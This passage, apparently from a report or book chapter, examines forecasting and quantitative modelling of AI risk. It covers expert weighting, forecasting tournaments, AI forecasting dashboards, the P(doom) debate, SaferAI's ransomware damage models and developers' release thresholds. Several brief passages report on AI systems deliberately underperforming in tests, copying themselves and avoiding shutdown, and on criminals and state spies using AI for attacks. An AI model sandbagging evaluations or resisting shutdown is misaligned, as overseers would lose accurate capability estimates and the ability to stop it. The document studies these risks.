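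None of these formulas accounts for how good each expert is. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out his method of weighting experts by performance in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert answers the questions of interest and perhaps ten "seed" questions from the same field, to which the organiser knows the answers. For each quantity she gives a median and a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below her ranges, 45% between the bottom of the range and the median, 45% between the median and the top, and 5% above.

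Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss those proportions by at least as much. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can avoid surprises by giving very wide ones. Her weight is the product of the two scores.

Suppose that of ten true values, one falls below an expert's ranges, four fall in the lower part and five in the upper part. Her calibration score is about 0.68. A colleague gives narrower ranges, and three values fall below them, two in the lower part, two in the upper part and three above. His calibration score is about 0.002. Even if his score for narrowness is twice hers, her weight is roughly 190 times his. Organisers often give no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

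Cooke's method depends on seed questions that resemble the real one. A volcanologist can answer questions about past eruptions, but nobody can write seed questions about past AI catastrophes. An organiser would have to use questions about, say, AI test scores, and assume that people who answer those well are also better at judging catastrophes.

### Under an hour of training

The strongest evidence that people can learn to give better probabilities comes from the US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments. The same tournaments supplied the 888,328 forecasts in the rounding study by Friedman, Baker and colleagues. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes four years of experiments between 2011 and 2015. Each year volunteers could choose from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.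 The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to training in probability that took less than an hour. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's. At that rate, someone who would have scored 0.20 without training would score between 0.178 and 0.188 with it.

Trainees learned to start from a reference class. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion. About 13% of all countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and about 17% of countries in the Middle East did, but they found no sign that analysts had considered such figures. An analyst who started at 17% would have had good reason to go higher because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. But to reach 95%, she would have needed evidence more than 90 times as likely if Iraq still had such weapons as if it didn't, and she might have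 noticed that the story told by the informant Curveball was not that strong.

The volunteers were unusually well educated, with two thirds reporting some graduate education, and we can't tell from the experiment which part of the training helped. Practice and cognitive ability also improved accuracy, largely independently of training. Still, few methods for improving judgement have passed a randomised test of this size, and the training takes only an hour.

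Prediction markets, where people bet on events, provide a broader record. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million resolved contracts and found that events priced at a given probability happened at about that rate, over periods from hours to years. The study also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), so good calibration overall doesn't guarantee good calibration on the questions that matter most.

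### A tournament about extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, tried these procedures on much harder questions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament ran from June to October and had four stages, as Rose Hadshar and the institute describe. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments.

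Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. In theory, the best way to do this is to think hard about the truth, because the others will be doing the same. That is plausible when there is evidence to think about, but when there is little, participants may do better by guessing which answers others consider respectable.

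Short-term questions don't have this problem. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how well the participants had predicted them. The table gives the average probabilities they had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

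| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four questions were independent, the combined likelihood ratio in the experts' favour would be about 65. But fast progress in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

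The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there the experts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to be the field where that expectation was more accurate. Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

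Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms did well because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even if its forecasts are accurate for years, an algorithm that always predicts no change will not predict an unprecedented catastrophe.

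### From benchmark scores to catastrophe

In the same tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The institute hoped that accuracy on the short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to believe, but the correlations between accuracy and views on long-term risk were all close to zero.

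This result is a problem for using Cooke's method here. If the accurate and inaccurate participants hold similar views about extinction, giving more weight to the accurate ones will barely change the combined estimate. The result doesn't show that the estimates are wrong, or that forecasting skill is useless for long-term questions. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of skill, which makes weak correlations hard to detect. The next large group of questions closes in 2030.

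A 2023 follow-up suggests that different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain little of the disagreement over extinction risk, even though superforecasters had underestimated that progress. Forecasting Research Institute staff recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. Both thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 (88% and 90%). Over the project, the worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by that date fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

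The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. They differed on how AI's abilities would lead to a catastrophe, and how fast. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the probability of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

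They also looked for questions that would settle the matter by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer to one such question should close only about 5% of the gap. The worried group came through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, so the 20% figure represents people chosen for their concern, not AI experts in general. Still, the two groups did not reach agreement even after the typical sceptic had worked for 80 hours and the typical worried participant for 31. Averaging 20% and 0.12% gives about 10%, which neither group believed.

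### The panel, the biology study and the dashboard

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 1% chance of this by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050.

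The wording of a question can change what an answer means. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel, it had to revise its report because of an error over how a question was framed, as noted in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked people to predict how panellists would later judge events, rather than to estimate the probability of the events themselves.

The panel's question about government restrictions shows how much exact wording matters. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released, but a policymaker who cares about government intervention in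 general would reasonably count it.

Two surveys allow a partial test of conditional forecasts. Experts in the biology study by Williams and colleagues expected the yearly risk of an epidemic to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test, which it soon did. Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group, whose median first-round estimate was still 0.3%. The two groups may have differed, or the second may have expected better safeguards. People may also be poor at predicting how news will change their minds. If so, conditional forecasts are an unreliable basis for deciding in advance when a developer should add safeguards.

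In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each week every model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and the dashboard shows the median. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the expert panel's figure, and the models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

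| Project | Event | Median estimate | Outcomes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament (2022) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) | 38 of 172 questions answered by mid-2025 |
| Biology study (2025) | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 people | 0.3% a year (experts) | AI passed the virology test early; the epidemic forecasts are for 2028 |
| Expert panel (2026) | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 5% (experts) | No published accuracy scores |
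| Dashboard (2026) | AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12.3% (AI models) | First six-month forecasts end in March 2027 |

The four models come from two companies, and their estimates are not independent. They have probably learned from much of the same text, and a model that searches the web can find the expert panel's published estimates. The models are also estimating risks from products like themselves, and the companies that make those products trained them. The dashboard's forecasts of smaller harms may be more useful than its headline figure. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that people can observe smaller losses, which might reveal something about the larger risks.

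### How well AI models forecast

The institute trusts AI models mainly because of their record on ordinary questions. In July 2026 it announced that they had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its own benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that parity here means no statistically detectable difference. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in a contest that summer on the forecasting site Metaculus. That margin could easily be due to chance, and a year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points.

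Some of this skill may come from copying market prices, because ForecastBench includes questions from prediction markets and models may see the market price before they answer. *The copier line* analysed 423,396 forecasts on such questions. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored significantly better after correction for multiple tests. However, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the market alone but still must have added some information, because averaging its forecasts with the market's beat the market. Prediction markets cannot provide a useful price for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect a payout.

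AI forecasters, like human ones, seem to be weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated it every year (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. The institute's panel answered a question about these problems in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025), so the institute will be able to check those forecasts too.

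Forecasters' record is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for several benchmarks were close to the results. The exception was Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This error matters for threat assessment because Cybench tests hacking skill.

Alexander also reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. A decision-maker needs conditional answers most, because she wants to know how the risk would change if she acted. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell her that. Suppose forecasters expect more cyberattacks in years when governments restrict AI models. It is much more likely that a dangerous new model leads to both than that the restrictions cause attacks.

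### The dispute over "more than 10%"

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Critics objected to the percentage more than to the warning. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that the public hears an expert estimate backed by evidence, when there are no data, model or track record behind it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) complains that the figure "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a wild claim. It also changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which would make the claim far more alarming. *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) lists similar figures from others in the industry, including 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

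Defenders reply that a probability simply states how strongly someone believes something. Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that this is true within a small subculture but misleading outside it. Most probabilities people encounter, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure. A client whose financial adviser gave her portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust would be angry to learn that he had guessed, even if the guess was sincere.

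Valentine's alternatives all have drawbacks. A speaker can explain that no good model exists and then give the number, but people will quote the number alone. She can say "a small but serious chance", which avoids false authority but leaves out the estimate. She can also quote the median from a survey, which is accurate but isn't what she believes. The first option still seems best, because a reader who finds the full statement learns both the estimate and how little supports it. Intelligence agencies have struggled to keep this same distinction between probability and confidence clear.

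The most developed case against using these numbers in policy is an older paper, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to past cases, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. She can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. Or she can ask the sceptic to trust her judgement, but forecasters' judgements differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government must justify restricting what people may do, and that none of these three methods is good enough. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a track record.

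Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long track record couldn't reveal who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be reasonably sure that the other forecaster would get the better Brier score. But the number is that large mostly because the questions differ. If both forecasters answer the same questions, about 100,000 forecasts are enough under the same assumptions.

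A forecaster who routinely gives one-in-a-million events a 1% probability is even easier to catch. If her estimates were right, the chance that none of 300 independent events she put at 1% would happen is only 5%. Few people will ever answer that many questions about rare events, but an AI model could do it in a day. The objection about past cases still stands, because skill at forecasting rare events in general might not carry over to extinction.

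Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who reject numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, predict that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, but readers can't tell how confident they are. Hickman also argues that numbers let readers track how opinion changes. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. During the same weeks, President Biden called an invasion "a distinct possibility" and Al Jazeera published an article saying it would not happen.

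One of Hickman's examples contains a mistake that supports the case for numbers. She imagines someone who puts the extinction risk at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge cyberattack using AI, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have found the error if she had written "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying" instead.

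The Ukraine forecasters had a deadline a year away and many earlier invasions to compare with, so their forecasts don't answer the objection about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an expert's unexplained estimate of 10% gives a government little reason to act. But their advice to prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible also implies a judgment about the risk, because a government that follows it will turn down any safeguard that is worthwhile only if the risk is high.

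Some people use the numbers to calculate the expected benefit of a safeguard. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a mathematician who doesn't claim to know how large the risk is, writes that if mathematicians could reduce it by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the change in risk, which we can't get from Hubinger's 10%. If their work reduced the risk by one in a billion, they would save about eight lives on average.

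A low estimate can mislead in a similar way. Some members of the expert panel doubted that AI would kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Their forecasts assume that governments will act, so they aren't a reason for governments to do nothing.

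## Quantitative models of harm from AI

A quantitative risk model breaks an estimate of harm into parts that people can dispute one at a time, whereas an expert who says that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe gives critics only a single number to argue about. The research organisation SaferAI published one of the first detailed models of this kind in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine types of cyberattack. Cyberattacks were a natural place to start because criminals already use AI for them, and police and security companies publish figures on past attacks.

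### From benchmark scores to dollars

The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. SaferAI's types of attacker, target and attack can combine in 560 ways, so it kept a few that were common and realistic, and in which AI was likely to help.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the steps that must succeed, and the damage from a successful attack.
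3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose a benchmark whose scores say something about how AI would change each factor.
5. Ask experts what value the factor would take if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Multiply the factors in a Monte Carlo simulation to get a range for the yearly damage.

SaferAI used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws. Some factors in the model are poorly matched to their benchmarks. For instance, the modeled chance that a victim pays a ransom depends on an AI's Cybench score, partly because some Cybench tasks involve encryption. Murray and colleagues admit that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiations.

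The fifth step takes the most work. For one scenario, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed. For the other eight scenarios, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five specialists, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible ones.

### Ransomware against smaller companies

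The human experts worked on a scenario in which criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom.

Murray and colleagues estimated that ten such groups exist, with a range from 1 to 40. Nobody has counted them. The estimate starts from an assumed 700 ransomware crews of all kinds, which they multiplied by rough shares for crews of this size that attack companies like these in this way. For the number of attempts they derived three figures, 150, 350 and 400 a year per group, and settled on 200. An attempt has nine uncertain steps, each with a 50% to 90% chance of success, and the attackers must complete all of them. The overall chance is 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery, so the yearly damage without AI is:

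10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million

Murray and colleagues could check part of their damage estimate against recorded ransom payments. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the members of these groups, total ransom payments would be about $600 million a year, and the recorded total for 2024 was $813 million. An assessor could not have compared a rating of "moderate risk" with that record. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage, so the check provides little evidence about the rest.

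The table also lists the most likely values that the simulated specialists gave for attackers with AI. Multiplying these values in the same way gives the totals in the fifth row.

| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Average damage | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
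| Product | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |
| Simulated range (5th to 95th percentile) | | $9 million to $1.75 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

On these figures, the AI of October 2025 makes the yearly damage about two and a half times as large, mainly because more attempts succeed. The simulation's own most likely total for that AI is $103 million, which is not comparable with the $102 million in the first column. Multiplying many uncertain factors produces a lopsided distribution, in which most results are low and a few are enormous, so its peak lies far below the product of the factors' individual peaks.

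The top of the range for October 2025 is about 200 times the bottom, and the range covers only uncertainty about the *average* yearly loss. Actual losses vary from year to year, so a single year's losses could fall outside the range even if the model were right.

Human experts estimated higher risk than the simulated experts did. Their probabilities for the individual steps were similar, within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high. If the human experts are right, the table understates the risk, and the results for the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated may do so too.

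### What the numbers are good for

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts find out exactly where they disagree. Two analysts may both believe that AI makes ransomware "significantly" worse, then discover from the model that one expects more criminals while the other expects the same criminals to succeed more often, two problems that need different defences.

Numerical estimates can also be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, its makers know to look for an error, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is compatible with almost any outcome. SaferAI ran a small test of whether reviewers would notice errors before outcomes are known. It secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the written reasons for them, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert, who objected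 to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the nine figures he accepted were right.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, because estimating with language models is still experimental. They think the results can guide comparisons, such as which kinds of attack deserve attention first. Such comparisons would be safe if the errors were similar in every scenario, since they would then largely cancel out. But in two of the nine scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers, but part of the drop came from how these experts expressed uncertainty.

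An invented example shows how this can happen. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose that without AI an attack most likely costs $1 million, with limits of $0.5 million and $10 million. The average is $2.4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI the most likely cost is $1.2 million, with limits of $0.8 million and $2 million. The average falls to $1.3 million, so AI appears to nearly halve the damage even though the expert's estimate for a typical attack rose. A ranking of the nine scenarios based on these results would depend partly on which ones contained this error.

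### Estimating damage or setting a limit

A regulator may care less about the expected damage than about whether an AI system takes a threat past some limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the variables it affects and every variable has a table of probabilities. SaferAI also calculates its totals with such a network. The main difference is that SaferAI follows individual attacks step by step, while Jackson and colleagues model the wider conditions, including defences, that together determine whether the threat crosses the limit.

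Suppose a regulator has agreed to pause an AI system's release if the chance of intolerable damage from phishing exceeds 30%. In this invented network, the chance depends on two things:

| | Weak email defences | Strong email defences |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds little to attacks | 10% | 2% |
| AI adds a lot to attacks | 60% | 20% |

If the regulator thinks each row and each column equally likely, the overall chance is 23%, and the release goes ahead. Tests then show that the AI adds a lot, which raises the chance to 40% and triggers a pause. If companies strengthen their defences, the chance falls to 20% and the pause can end. The regulator can see which fact changed the decision, and a critic can challenge any of the four percentages.

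Large networks are much harder to fill in, because an event with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities and an event with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't show attackers and defenders each improving in response to the other. SaferAI keeps its network small by making each attack step depend only on the previous step and a benchmark score. It also leaves out defenders' reactions to AI.

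*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) compares the two approaches, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. It favours neither, and found no agreement on which structure suits which risk. Participants were wary of benchmarks, which can show that an ability exists but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. The paper also criticises most current models for treating their inputs as independent. The number of pairs that might be related rises from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. In the ransomware model, for example, more criminals would presumably join in if attacks succeeded more often, but SaferAI doesn't measure that connection.

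People who developed each approach helped write the workshop paper, so its comparison is well informed but not independent. For a company deciding which defence to buy, the step-by-step model seems more useful because it shows where attackers are most likely to fail. The threshold approach fits a regulator's decision better, but it needs more accurate numbers. If the limit for the ransomware scenario were $500 million a year, it would fall well within the range of $9 million to $1.75 billion, and the decision would depend on how cautious the regulator wanted to be.

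### A wider search with rougher numbers

SaferAI's choice of scenarios favours attacks that have happened before. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) try to search more widely in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Nuclear engineers can list a reactor's parts and ask how each might fail. A general-purpose AI system has no such list, so Wisakanto and colleagues list the system's features instead. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues describes four groups of features: what the system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which areas of life it could affect.

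Assessors ask what harm each feature on the list could cause, alone or in combination with others. They consider incompetence as well as skill, since a system that gives bad medical advice can be as dangerous as one that gives good advice to a poisoner. They then trace each path forwards from the feature to the harm, and backwards from the harm to the features that would make it possible. They record the results in a report card, along with the assumptions behind them.

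To estimate likelihood, assessors multiply the chance that the ability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If these are 50%, 1% and 10%, the result is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Assessors report a broad band instead of this figure and combine it with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, in a risk matrix.

The bands cover whole orders of magnitude, so they can distinguish one chance in a thousand from one in a million. But like any risk matrix, this one can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* raises the more practical objection that such a systematic search may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. An organisation could use the list of features to look for threats it has missed, then model only a few of them in detail.

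### Harms with no baseline

SaferAI also intends its method for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but as of 2025 it had tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. The third step, estimating the risk without AI, is much harder for the other threats. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident data, while the base rate of attempts at sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero. The absence of attacks puts an upper limit on the baseline, but nearly everything else in the estimate has to come from expert judgment.

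Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, has no baseline because it can't happen without AI. For the ransomware scenario, experts only had to estimate how much AI would change an existing figure. They would have to estimate the risk of loss of control from scratch, because any multiple of zero is zero. Murray and colleagues say the same about new kinds of attack, and add that a threat nobody has thought of needs a different approach from theirs.

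Test results are also less trustworthy for this risk. An AI system might deliberately do badly in tests, or the testers might fail to bring out its full ability. Either would lower every estimate that depends on benchmark scores at once. In its methodology paper, SaferAI expects that this possibility would outweigh every other input in a model that allowed for it.

These are good reasons to treat loss of control more qualitatively. Analysts can still complete the first two steps, choosing scenarios and tracing how each would unfold, and look for places where someone could intervene. According to the workshop paper, most work on catastrophic risks from AI still takes this form. The paper describes a third SaferAI study, in which Touzet and colleagues recommend requiring guarantees against outcomes that are unacceptable under any circumstances and estimating probabilities for the remaining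 risks. A developer would then have to show that the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, which may be harder than estimating the outcome's probability.

### Keeping the cyber model up to date

The model's inputs go out of date as AI improves. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, while SaferAI's "best AI" of October 2025 solved 55% of them and 12.5% of the tasks in BountyBench. In the scenario about large power networks, the simulated experts said that the AI of 2025 could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated attacks on software flaws, but they expected an AI that solved every benchmark task to do so. The model therefore allows for this change but does not estimate when it will happen.

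SaferAI's simulated experts produced an estimate that the AI of the time would hinder spies working for the most capable states. But in their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues recount an Anthropic investigation from November 2025, which found that a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of its tactical operations. One campaign can't show how often AI helps such attackers, but it is a good reason to re-examine SaferAI's estimate.

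The estimate of 200 attempts a year per group may also become outdated. Murray and colleagues based it largely on labour, assuming that an average attempt took about five working days and that six of a group's ten members worked on attacks. Jackson and colleagues also describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to run a data extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month. In SaferAI's model, a ten-person group without AI makes only about 13 successful attacks in a year. The comparison is rough, because the ransomware groups also have to encrypt their victims' files, and a company is more likely to publicise a striking case than an ordinary one. But it suggests that AI could let attackers do more in the same number of working days. The simulated experts raised the number of attempts only to 250, even for an AI that solved both benchmarks,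 because they expected police attention and a lack of infrastructure to limit attackers.

Better benchmark scores would not fully update the model, because its highest setting is an AI that solves the hardest tasks, and every stronger AI gets the same risk estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI to attack, could be a better indicator. The workshop paper supports such open-ended tests because they are closer to real conditions.

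SaferAI's choice of scenarios also needs review every year, because its methodology paper justified the focus on familiar attacks on the grounds that new kinds would probably make up a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. SaferAI also assumes that attackers have full use of the best AI, either by getting round its safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model, which anyone can download. If open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, a revised ransomware model should have separate settings for the two.

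A general rise in cyberattacks would be consistent with SaferAI's model but would provide little evidence for its numbers, because it would fit the statement "AI will probably make familiar attacks more common" equally well. The methodology paper also notes that AI's abilities and the attack figures are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a rise to any particular level of ability. Even a measured loss would do little to test the estimates, because $500 million a year from the ransomware scenario would fit both the October 2025 range and the range for an AI that solves both benchmarks.

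One of SaferAI's forecasts is almost specific enough to score. The methodology paper says that one of its models predicts a "substantial" increase in double-extortion attacks per criminal group once AI solves all of BountyBench, large enough for security companies to notice. SaferAI criticises words like "substantial" in qualitative assessments, and here the word could describe either of two different increases. On the simulated experts' most likely values, attempts per group would rise by about 16%, from 215 a year in October 2025 to 250, while successful attacks would rise by about 50%, from 24 to 35. A security company that recorded a 20% increase couldn't say whether the forecast had come true.

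To make the forecast scorable, SaferAI would have to state whether it means attempts or successes, how large an increase it expects, by what date, and whose records it will use. Successes would be better, because victims and criminals seldom report failed attacks. Someone would also have to count the active groups, and SaferAI's own estimate ranges from 1 to 40. Controlled trials avoid this problem, since the researchers know how many people take part and how many attempts fail. SaferAI hopes to register predictions before such trials begin, which would test its estimates of how much AI helps criminals, but not its estimates of how many will use it.

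## How AI developers and regulators reach risk judgements

Most large AI developers set thresholds in advance to decide whether to release a model. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back, and it explains its decision mostly in words.

### What a threshold measures

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on compute, capability and risk. A compute threshold applies to the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts general-purpose models above 10²⁵ calculations in a stricter category. Compute is easy to measure early but is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer study. A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, such as helping a beginner make a known weapon. A risk threshold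 sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given severity.

Regulators in other industries use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain, the yearly risk of death that a nuclear plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

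Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle. A company that has already said how much risk it will accept can't easily raise the limit after seeing the results, and it can compare very different dangers on one scale. But estimates of risk from AI are highly unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a risk threshold has a reason to produce a low estimate. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then act mainly on the capability thresholds. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if the estimates improved. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

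Companies can also understate a model's abilities by testing it half-heartedly, but an outsider with access to the model can repeat the tests. No one can run a similar test to check an estimate of how many terrorists will use the model.

### From a limit on risk to a test score

Righetti applied part of this procedure to lone attackers who might start an epidemic. He identified three technical barriers that make such attacks very unlikely today, and proposed capability thresholds that would show whether AI was weakening them.

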